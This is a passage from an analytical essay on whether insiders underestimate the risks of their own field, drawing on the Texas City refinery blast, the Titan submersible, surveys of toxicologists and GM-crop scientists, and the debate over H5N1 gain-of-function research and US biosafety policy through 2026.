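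Investigators disagreed about why this happened, as they had over Challenger. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the Baker panel found no evidence that BP deliberately cut safety to save money. The Chemical Safety Board had blamed the disaster on "drastic cost-cutting". Both could be right, because an executive who orders every plant to spend less may never choose to weaken a particular safety system, but may still leave a plant manager no way to meet the target except by weakening one.

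The panel also found that all five of BP's US refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice, which one careless crew at Texas City can't explain. A culture shared across the refineries could explain it, but so could a shared budget.

### OceanGate's Titan

BP's executives worked far from the towers and vent stacks, but Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, was piloting Titan himself when it imploded more than 3,300 metres down. His case suggests that managers can misjudge danger even when they bear it themselves.

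According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the implosion of OceanGate's Titan submersible began when the hull lost its structural integrity. The hull was made of carbon fibre with titanium sections glued to its ends, and OceanGate had not analysed how many dives it could survive. To warn of failing fibres, the company relied heavily on sensors that measured strain in the hull and detected the sound of cracking.

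OceanGate retired Titan's first hull in 2019 after finding damage. But when the strain readings from the replacement hull shifted after an incident on dive 80, the company kept diving without properly inspecting it. It treated a return to the surface as better evidence than the warning from its monitoring system. Titan imploded on dive 88. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the report of a separate investigation, also concluded that OceanGate had analysed the strain and acoustic data badly.

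In other ways OceanGate was very unlike NASA. Vaughan found that people at NASA followed their procedures carefully while the standards behind them slipped, but the Coast Guard found "glaring disparities" between OceanGate's written safety rules and what its staff did. No outside body had certified its submersible, Titan. The Jerusalem Post reports that Titan repeatedly went down to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650 metres. Normalization of deviance explains the dives after dive 80 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why OceanGate avoided outside checks from early on.

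The Coast Guard's findings also suggest that Rush misled others about Titan while believing in it himself. He persistently presented the submersible as indestructible, based on safety margins that nobody had confirmed. This was at least partly strategic, since passengers and regulators were more likely to cooperate if they thought the vessel was safe. Yet he kept diving in it. His deception was compatible with his confidence, just as mortgage fraud was compatible with optimism about house prices. A man who is sure that his submersible will hold can exaggerate its engineering and see this as a way around needless obstacles.

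Going aboard gave Rush a strong reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk, but it didn't make his estimate accurate. It may even have made an accurate estimate harder to face, as with Akerlof and Dickens's frightened workers. He also had much more than his life at stake, including a company that was short of money and had customers waiting. Each dive he survived gave him the same false reassurance as the shuttle's 24 landings.

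Rush's power within the company made it less likely that anyone would correct him. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that Rush "exerted full control over every facet" of operations and engineering. The company fired senior staff and used the threat of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Those who remained were therefore more likely to agree with Rush or keep quiet. By the 2023 expedition, OceanGate had no outside oversight and no experienced employees who might have stopped him from ignoring inspections and data.

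The people OceanGate fired included its director of marine operations, who had written a report on the first hull. He filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 2018. The agency did not investigate in time, and the Coast Guard concluded that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its plans to dive to the Titanic.

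## Do experts employed by an industry see less risk in it?

OceanGate probably ended up with a more confident staff by firing people who doubted its submersible. If an industry's experts see less risk in it than equally qualified experts elsewhere, similar selection could be the reason, or the job could have changed their judgement. Researchers call a difference in risk judgements between experts with different types of employer an affiliation effect. Surveys have found this effect in several fields, usually with industry experts seeing less risk, but its size varies a lot.

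### Cancer tests on animals

Toxicologists can't deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen, so they give large doses to rats and mice, then judge whether the results apply to humans. Experts can disagree about whether they do without anyone making an obvious mistake, and their conclusions affect how strictly governments regulate a chemical.

Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who control hazards in workplaces. Among those working in industry, 27% agreed that a substance that conclusively causes tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans, compared with 69% of those in government. Some 80% in industry said carcinogens have a threshold, meaning a dose below which they do no harm, compared with 37% in government. A committee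 of the US National Academy of Sciences found no conclusive biological evidence for or against a threshold. The differences between employers remained after Lynn allowed for age, region, religion and father's education.

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, put a similar statement to American toxicologists: if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. An abridged version by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, also called *Intuitive Toxicology*, gives the sample as 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. The survey was then repeated abroad by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, with 150 Canadian toxicologists, and by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, with 312 British ones. These are the shares who accepted the step from animals to people:

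| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn, US occupational health specialists | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| Kraus and colleagues, US toxicologists | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Slovic and colleagues, Canadian toxicologists | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Slovic and colleagues, British toxicologists | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry respondents came lowest in every survey, but the gap between industry and universities shrank from 27 points among American toxicologists to 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. By a rough calculation, neither of the two smaller gaps is large enough on its own to rule out chance, and only about a third of the Canadian and British toxicologists replied. Still, four surveys with the same pattern are better evidence than any one of them. Neil and colleagues describe how often American toxicologists faced each other as opposing experts in court, which may have made them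 more divided.

A second statement, which didn't mention cancer, was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Canada about 70% of toxicologists agreed with it, whoever employed them. In Britain 52% of those in industry agreed, compared with 37% of academics. So industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more, until a test found cancer. Agreement among the British industry toxicologists then fell from 52% to 30%, while among academics it barely changed.

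This resembles the behaviour of the coffee drinkers in Kunda's study, who doubted an article only when it threatened them, but it could also have an innocent explanation. Very large doses can cause tumours by damaging tissue, and 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overstate human cancer risk for this reason. If a test gives many false positives, a positive result deserves less trust than a negative one. Toxicologists in industry had done more testing and may have known this better. Trust also fell among government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, from 50% to 35% in Britain and from 68% to 56% in Canada.

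### Nuclear waste, modified crops and oil

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers in which perceived risk varied with employer, independently of field. Scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than business consultants and scientists in federal organizations or private research laboratories did.

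The federal scientists' result is surprising because government employees were the most cautious group in Lynn's interviews. The likely reason is that the two groups' employers did different work. Lynn's government scientists worked in occupational health. The sample that included the federal scientists appears to be the one that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues describe in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. It came from Colorado and New Mexico, which both had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear materials. A scientist at one of those facilities was an insider as well as a government employee.

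For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists about genetically modified (GM) crops. Each scientist ranked 36 statements from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, and the researchers sorted those with similar rankings into two groups. One group, with 31 people in the main analysis, stressed that the crops' effects on the environment were unpredictable. The other, with 25, considered the crops useful and not inherently riskier than conventional ones. All 11 scientists employed by the GM industry were in the second group.

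The groups seldom contradicted each other directly. The cautious scientists felt strongly about the complexity of ecosystems, on which the favourable ones were close to neutral. The favourable scientists felt strongly about food supply and pesticide use, which mattered less to the cautious ones. One exception was industry research, which the cautious group distrusted because of commercial influence. The favourable group, which included nearly everyone with industry money, firmly rejected that criticism.

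Comparing scientists from one discipline removes some of the difference in training. Among the molecular biologists and scientists in closely related fields, Kvakkestad and colleagues found that those with industry funding were significantly more likely to be favourable. Splitting the same people by workplace as well gives a more complicated picture:

| Workplace and funding | Cautious | Favourable |
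|---|---|---|
| University, public money only | 3 | 7 |
| University, some industry money | 1 | 5 |
| GM industry | 0 | 10 |
| Non-commercial foundation, studying risks | 4 | 0 |

Industry money made little visible difference within universities, where seven out of ten scientists were favourable without it and five out of six with it. The overall result came largely from the companies and the foundation, where everyone agreed with their colleagues. Kvakkestad and colleagues say that these workplaces may have recruited people who already held the view, or may have shaped their views after they arrived. Only six of the university scientists had industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of funding.

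Four conventional plant breeders at a company that did no genetic engineering were all cautious about GM crops, while two at universities were favourable. We would expect this if self-interest shaped breeders' views, since the company sold a rival product, but six people are too few to show much.

People who work near the same industry also hold different opinions. In a 2012 study, Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer analysed survey answers from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, where the oil industry is a major employer. The largest group, 36%, thought humans were the main cause of climate change, while 24% attributed it to natural cycles.

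### How hiring can produce the whole gap

Suppose five equally careful people study the same evidence about a technology and estimate its chance of causing a disaster at 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 40%, a mean of 14.8%. If only those with estimates of 10% or below are willing to work on it, the insiders' estimates average 4.7% and the other two people's average 30%, even though nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

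This selection can still mislead the insiders. One who asks colleagues for a second opinion will hear only low estimates, and may conclude that experts agree the risk is 10% at most. If all five experts are equally well informed, the mean of their estimates is a better guide to the risk than the mean of the three who took the job. An insider should therefore ask what the people who turned the job down believed.

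Selection this mild has a large effect compared with the biases in the experiments. A drop from 14.8% to 4.7% cuts the estimated odds of disaster by a factor of about 3.5. Being assigned a side in a debating tournament cut the estimated odds of an inconvenient fact by about 13%, so it would take nine successive shifts of that size to match the effect of selection.

The same reasoning applies to the toxicologists. For selection to explain the whole American gap, the odds of working in industry rather than at a university would have to be 3.4 times as high for toxicologists who rejected the statement about animal cancers as for those who accepted it. The Canadian gap would require odds 1.9 times as high, and the British gap 1.5 times. Someone who thinks most chemicals are harmless could easily be twice as willing to join a chemical company, so selection alone could plausibly explain the Canadian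 and British gaps, but the American gap would require much stronger selection.

The British survey, which asked people to rate 29 hazards, provides some direct evidence for selection. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to call chemical pollution in the workplace a moderate or high risk, as self-interest would predict. But the gap was also over 15 points for suntanning, alcoholic drinks and nuclear reactors, which most industry toxicologists probably had no financial reason to defend. Industry may attract or keep people who worry less about risk in general. Slovic and colleagues found signs of such a tendency in Canada, where toxicologists who rated one hazard high tended to rate almost all the others high, even hazards as different as nuclear power and street drugs.

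The different shares of women in the two groups may also explain a small part of the gap. Women made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists, and they rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to rate a hazard as moderate or high, this difference in staffing would produce a gap of only about 3 points.

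### Training and values

Experts from different disciplines can disagree about risk even when they share an employer. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* describes Maria Powell's interviews with nanotechnology researchers, mostly physicists and chemists. None was particularly worried about the technology's risks, and they were frustrated that the public saw it as new and therefore dangerous. Powell also interviewed scientists at the same university who studied the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, and most were worried about new and possibly substantial risks. Both groups had the same employer, so that can't explain the disagreement. Their training could, and so could self-interest, because the physicists and chemists had their own research to protect.

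Training probably explains part of the dispute over GM crops as well, since all 13 ecologists were in the cautious group. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. When people trained may also matter. Lynn found that older academics were more likely than younger ones to believe that carcinogens have safe thresholds, and suggested that the older group had entered the field when workers' exposures were so high that later rules looked overprotective. But people also choose what to study, so their attitudes to risk may influence which field they enter before they have an employer.

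The evidence on political values is mixed. In Lynn's study, 75 people had voted for Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter in 1980. Of these, 63% of those who believed in thresholds had chosen Reagan, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. Industry scientists were also generally more conservative. Their politics may have influenced their scientific views, or a career in industry may have influenced both. In the nuclear waste survey, by contrast, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists.

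General attitudes can affect how experts read data even when they have nothing to gain. The Canadian toxicologists read a table of results from four experiments on rats and mice and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. They knew the substance only as "Chemical B", so few could have had a stake in it. Only eight matched an official US panel's conclusions on all four experiments. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer also tended to see a high risk in nuclear power. The four best predictors together accounted for about 16% of the variation in these judgements, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

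Some of the gap between scientists with different employers may come from how much proof they require, even when they agree on the size of the risk. Two toxicologists could both think there is a 60% chance that a chemical causes cancer in humans, but one might call that "reasonably sure" while the other might want 90%. The dispute on the night before Challenger's launch was also about how much proof to require. Lynn's industry scientists cared about preventing cancer: 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, and most wanted to keep the existing rules protecting workers. Few wanted stricter rules, while 80% of government scientists did.

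### Experts who worry more than the public

Experts usually see less risk in a technology than the public does, but there are exceptions. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 American adults. The public was more worried about five of seven possible drawbacks, including lost privacy, lost jobs and an arms race, but the scientists were more worried about pollution and new health problems.

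Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers had been discussing the lack of research on these hazards, while the news media had given the hazards little attention. Insiders openly discussed a danger the public had barely heard of, even though it reflected badly on their own field, which counts against any claim that insiders always play down the risks of their work. This doesn't contradict Powell's interviews, because a physicist can worry more than the average citizen and still worry less than a toxicologist. The survey did not compare scientists by employer, so it doesn't show whether company researchers were as worried as academic ones.

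In a 2001 review of nine studies comparing experts with lay people, Gene Rowe and George Wright found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Many of the studies didn't separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also go with lower estimates of risk. For example, about 77% of the Canadian toxicologists were men, which may partly explain why they saw less risk than the public.

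The same criticism applies to comparisons by employer. Toxicologists in industry differ from academics in the tests they run and the risk assessments they have done, as well as in who pays them. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the differences by affiliation were reliable, but that their survey could not distinguish between the possible causes.

### Studies that could separate the causes

All the surveys that compared toxicologists questioned them after they had chosen their employers. Researchers could instead question them at graduation and again several years later. Suppose 49% of those who go into universities accept the statement about animal cancers both times, while 30% of those who go into industry accept it at graduation and 22% accept it five years later. Selection would then explain 19 points of the final 27-point gap, and something that happened during those five years would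 explain the other 8. The same method would work for AI researchers who join companies. The second survey would have to include people who had since quit, because if worried employees leave, the share can fall among those who remain even if nobody changes their mind.

People who move from industry to a university keep what they learned but lose their industry salary and colleagues. If they then start to see more risk, better knowledge probably doesn't explain why they saw less before. But some people move because their views have already changed. Plant closures are a better test because everyone loses their job, whatever they think of the product.

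Separating the effect of money from that of colleagues would take a different study design. A company could fund university scientists by lottery, choosing among applicants of equal merit. The winners and losers would have the same training and the same kind of workplace, so if the winners later saw less risk in the company's products than the losers did, the funding would be the cause. It could act through gratitude, hope of another grant, or closer contact with the company's staff.

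Another option is to hide which substance the experts are judging. *The Interplay of Science, Values, and Experiences Among Scientists* (1992) describes a telephone experiment with 1,461 epidemiologists, toxicologists, physicians and other scientists. Each heard a summary of mainstream scientific thinking on dioxin, radon or secondhand smoke, but the interviewers named the substance to only half of them. Researchers could repeat this with toxicologists from a company that makes a chemical and from one that doesn't. If the first company's staff are more relaxed about risk in general, they should give lower estimates whether or not they know the name. If they are protecting their product, the gap between the two companies' estimates should appear or widen only when they know the name.

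## Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens and materials

University toxicologists were more willing than their industry colleagues to take cancer in rats as a sign of risk to people. But university scientists also run hazardous workplaces, where they are the insiders. Although they seldom have a product to defend, strict safety rules can delay their work, lose them grants and publications, and occasionally end a line of research.

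### How safe scientists feel at work

In 2012 a safety centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed about 2,400 scientists, mostly in the United States and Britain. A few years earlier Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, had died of burns from a fire in one of the university's laboratories. According to Nature's report, reprinted in Scientific American as *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, 86% of respondents thought their laboratory was a safe place to work. Just under half had been injured, for example by an animal bite or by inhaling a chemical, and 30% had witnessed an injury that needed medical attention. Only 60% had received training on the specific hazards they handled.

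These answers don't prove that the scientists were wrong about the risk. Most injuries were cuts and needle pricks, and someone can get several of those over a career in a well-run laboratory. Working alone is more worrying because it makes any serious accident worse, and about two-thirds said people in their laboratory worked alone at least several times a week. Some respondents described injuries as part of the job, much as Midgley had described lead poisoning. One scientist who had been scratched by a monkey wrote that it was "bound to happen in that line of work."

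Senior scientists were more satisfied with safety than junior ones. The second row of this table comes from EHS Today:

| Answer | Junior scientists | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|
| People work alone in the laboratory every day | About 40% | 26% |
| Appropriate safety measures are in place | 69% | 94% |
| Safety takes precedence over all other priorities | 12% | 36% |

Managers at BP's refineries were also more positive than the people who ran the equipment. The senior scientists may simply have known less. More than half of the junior scientists spent over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with a fifth of the senior ones, and over a quarter of the junior scientists had hidden an injury from their supervisor.

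The survey went by e-mail to people registered on Nature's website and to research leaders, who could pass it on, so the respondents may not be typical. A firm that sells safety-compliance software, and so gains if laboratories look unsafe, helped launch it.

In 2016, Imke Schröder and colleagues used the same survey to compare universities, government and industry, and found that university researchers were laxer about protective equipment than industry researchers. This is the reverse of the usual affiliation effect. But employers can make staff wear goggles, and companies can discipline staff more easily than universities can discipline professors, so the comparison is better evidence about supervision than about belief.

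Nobody can check these perceptions against a reliable accident rate. Dana Ménard and John Trant concluded in a 2020 review that research on academic laboratory safety was underdeveloped, and that nobody had gathered the data needed to show whether attitudes and behaviour were changing. Calculating a rate requires counts of accidents and of laboratories or hours worked, and both are incomplete. Cohen, Ren and colleagues write in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) that the number of laboratories worldwide at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, is unknown but at least in the thousands.

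In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the institutions it supports to report significant accidents, but its rules cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft NIH policy would extend the rules to cover work with unmodified disease agents and require institutions to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection (NIH, 2026). The public comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

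### The dispute over transmissible bird flu

Poor accident data matter most where one infection could start a pandemic. H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. Around 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both teams used ferrets, whose response to flu resembles that of humans, and that both had NIH funding. The teams wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape, or that someone would copy the work to make a weapon.

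In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments on flu and two other groups of viruses. Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk by multiplying two probabilities:

$$P(\text{pandemic}) = P(\text{a worker is infected}) \times P(\text{the infection spreads widely})$$

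The estimate of how often laboratory workers get infected came from federal records of laboratories that handle listed dangerous agents. Workers had caught four infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The estimate of the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic, 5% to 60%, came from models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that one laboratory working for one year would start a pandemic.

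To estimate the deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics did, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. In a population of 7 billion, that means about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths (the article first printed lower totals). The expected toll is therefore roughly 2,000 to 2 million deaths per laboratory-year. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how deadly an altered virus would be.

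Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used the same 0.2% but considered ten laboratories working for ten years. The chance of at least one escape is then

$$1-(1-0.002)^{10\times10} \approx 18\%$$

They put the chance that an infected worker would seed a pandemic at 1% to 30%, so the whole programme's risk would be about 0.2% to 5%. Their headline figure, a worst case of 27%, depended on a much higher escape rate of 2.4% a year. That rate came from the Department of Homeland Security's first assessment of an animal-disease laboratory planned for Kansas, which gave a 70% chance of a foot-and-mouth release over 50 years.

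The department later cut its estimate from 70% to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates." Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee because its members had "no skin in the game." That is a fair reason to discount the department's revision, but the first estimate could still be wrong for flu, because foot-and-mouth is a livestock disease that can escape in other ways. With the revised figure, the same arithmetic would reduce their worst case from 27% to about 0.07%.

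### Why Fouchier's estimate was 40 million times lower

In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that his own laboratory could expect an infection that spread to others far less than once every 33 billion years. He kept his critics' method and changed the numbers:

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Klotz and Sylvester | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
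| Chance of an infection | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 0.2% per laboratory-year | Under 1 in 70,000 per worker-year |
| Better containment and training | No adjustment | No adjustment | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | No adjustment | Divide by about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | No adjustment | Divide by 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 1% to 30% | 5% to 60% before adjustments |
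| Infected worker gives off less virus | No adjustment | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | No adjustment | No adjustment | Divide by 2 |
| Result per laboratory-year | About 0.01% to 0.1% | About 0.002% to 0.06% | At most 3 in 100 billion |

Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory, so his starting rate is about 1 in 7,000 per laboratory-year, 14 times lower than his critics'. The next three adjustments divide the risk by about 140, and the last three divide it by 20,000. Combined with the lower starting rate, they make his estimate about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap, counted in orders of magnitude.

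Fouchier lowered the starting rate because none of the recorded infections involved a virus. But zero cases in 70,000 worker-years is also compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 70,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised this problem in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* and pointed out that viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries. They also objected that many people with permission to enter these laboratories may spend little time there. At one US institute that counted hours actually worked, staff had caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time year, which is more than 600 times Fouchier's starting figure.

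Fouchier's factor of 10 for better containment reflected real precautions. Staff handled the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets and worked in pairs with the animals, neither of which is standard at biosafety level 3. He knew the facility far better than his critics did, and an adjustment for these precautions seems fair, though he acknowledged that the factor of 10 was an assumption.

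The factors of 100 are harder to defend. Fouchier assumed that vaccination and drugs would cut the amount of virus an infected worker shed by a factor of 100. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical studies that infectiousness would fall five- to eightfold, if the drugs worked on the altered virus at all. Fouchier also assumed that quarantine would reduce a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none, but quarantine can do this only if somebody notices the exposure.

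Multiplying the factors treats each precaution as an independent barrier, but a worker who doesn't notice an exposure gets neither drugs nor quarantine. By Fouchier's figures, those two precautions together divide the risk by 500. Suppose one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, and the precautions work as he says in the other nine. The remaining risk is then

$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{500} \approx 0.10$$

so the precautions divide the risk by only about 10, and his final estimate should be 50 times higher. The one-in-ten figure is an illustration, but a model by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, gave a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect an escape at all, as Klotz and Sylvester report. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also sent dangerous material out of containment by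 mistake in three incidents, each time believing it was harmless. Cabinets and quarantine rules in the first laboratory don't protect people in the second.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may be too high for the opposite reason, since it doesn't account for the extra precautions a careful laboratory takes. They listed five reasons why it might overstate the risk and three why it might understate it. A more detailed assessment, which NIH commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Dividing the lowest figure among a hundred American laboratories would still give each one thousands of times the risk that Fouchier calculated for his own.

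Fouchier argued that a virus altered in ferrets might spread poorly among humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also weaken the case for the experiments. If only one altered strain in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials who used the results to identify threatening wild viruses would pick the wrong strain three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that ferrets could still teach scientists how airborne spread works. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) later found that spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in human spread between flu subtypes. This suggests that ferrets are a useful but unreliable guide, and that a good part of both the risk and the benefit remains.

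### What each side stood to lose

Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and NIH funded his research on transmission and that he was an inventor on a related patent. If his critics had won, he could have lost the research programme that made him famous. Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard and Inglesby worked at a centre for health security. Both had reputations as critics to protect, and they wanted funders to consider moving money from this research to other work on infectious disease. Klotz belonged to an arms-control organisation and Sylvester taught journalism. None of these four critics had a laboratory that a ban would have closed.

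All of Fouchier's adjustments lowered his estimate of the risk, like NASA's changes to its engine rules. He conceded that the federal records understate the infection rate at level 3, because they mix in laboratories at other levels, but he didn't correct for this. Replies to critics are usually one-sided, so this is only moderate evidence of bias.

Lipsitch and Inglesby quote Fouchier as first calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." Once the danger became a reason to stop the work, he argued that the virus would probably spread poorly among people. New information may explain part of this change, since he had presented data showing that the virus spread less readily between ferrets than seasonal flu did. But Michael Imperiale, a member of the US biosecurity board that had reviewed the paper, said the comparison was new to him. Either of Fouchier's statements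 could have been strategic, and neither shows what he privately believed.

Routine testing of staff would help settle the argument because it would catch unnoticed infections. Cohen and colleagues simulated what would happen after one worker caught a virus resembling the original strain of Covid-19. Without testing, 42% of the simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 people. Weekly testing reduced this to between 20% and 30%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly infected people isolated.

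High-containment laboratories don't normally test their workers for infection. Researchers told Cohen that managers might consider testing unnecessary given their existing precautions, or worry about the cost and false alarms. The model leaves out false alarms, which are a real drawback. Still, a manager who is sure that infections almost never happen will see little point in testing for them, and without tests the records will continue to support that view.

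### American policy up to 2026

The 2014 funding pause ended in 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case reviews. In May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more studies, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). A year later President Trump ordered agencies to write a stricter policy and to suspend federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

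In July 2026, the U.S. government released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the work could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review any research that might have such an outcome before an agency can fund it. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, which is close to what Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for in 2014.

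The lead researcher, who wants the funding, makes the first judgement and must state in writing whether the proposal meets the definitions. A "yes" leads to a risk-benefit analysis and, if an agency is considering funding the work, a plan for reducing the risks and about three months of review. A researcher who falsely answers "no" could lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies also check the statements, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

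The definition depends on whether experts would expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which is vague enough for a researcher to decide sincerely that a promising experiment falls just outside the definition. The penalties could also lead cautious researchers to drop safe work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who had spent years calling for stricter control, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". That is some evidence that he didn't simply want any restriction he could get.

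The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objected that stopping research in several of the policy's broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The policy could end some members' work, but those members are also the people most likely to know which experiments help. Agencies were due to start applying the policy in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The funding ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and the government says it would need further legal powers to stop that work.

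### Scientists who questioned their own work

Flu researchers once paused experiments before the government required them to. In early 2012, while the US biosecurity board was examining the two papers, an international group announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The researchers acted under heavy outside pressure and later resumed the work. In three other cases, insiders raised the alarm themselves.

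In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Teller and two colleagues set out a fuller argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the gas would lose energy faster than it gained it. They admitted that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and deserved further work.

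The physicists wanted the bomb to be possible and feared that Germany would build one first, and both gave them a reason to accept a reassuring answer. But if that answer had been wrong, they and their families would have died with everyone else, and any competent physicist on the project could check the calculation. The project continued while they worked it out, so this case shows insiders taking an extreme risk seriously without giving anything up for it.

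Molecular biologists voluntarily paused some of their own research in 1974 because of its possible risks. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after other scientists objected that the bacteria might spread and cause cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to the suspected risk, while the most dangerous experiments should wait.

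NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes those rules as the foundation of much of today's biosafety system, which the draft policy of August 2026 would replace. The Asilomar organisers had an interest in acting first, since politicians might have written harsher rules. They also largely kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

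The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which rely on recognising molecules by their shape, and might have few natural predators. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards creating one, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who abandoned the project. The 2026 US policy bars federal agencies from funding research to create mirror organisms.

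### Whether these cases support a rule

The cases differ on most of the features that might explain why the scientists acted:

| Case | What insiders did | Already invested | Competition | How the harm would happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | Checked while work continued | Little at first, then a vast sum | A feared German bomb | Clear enough to calculate |
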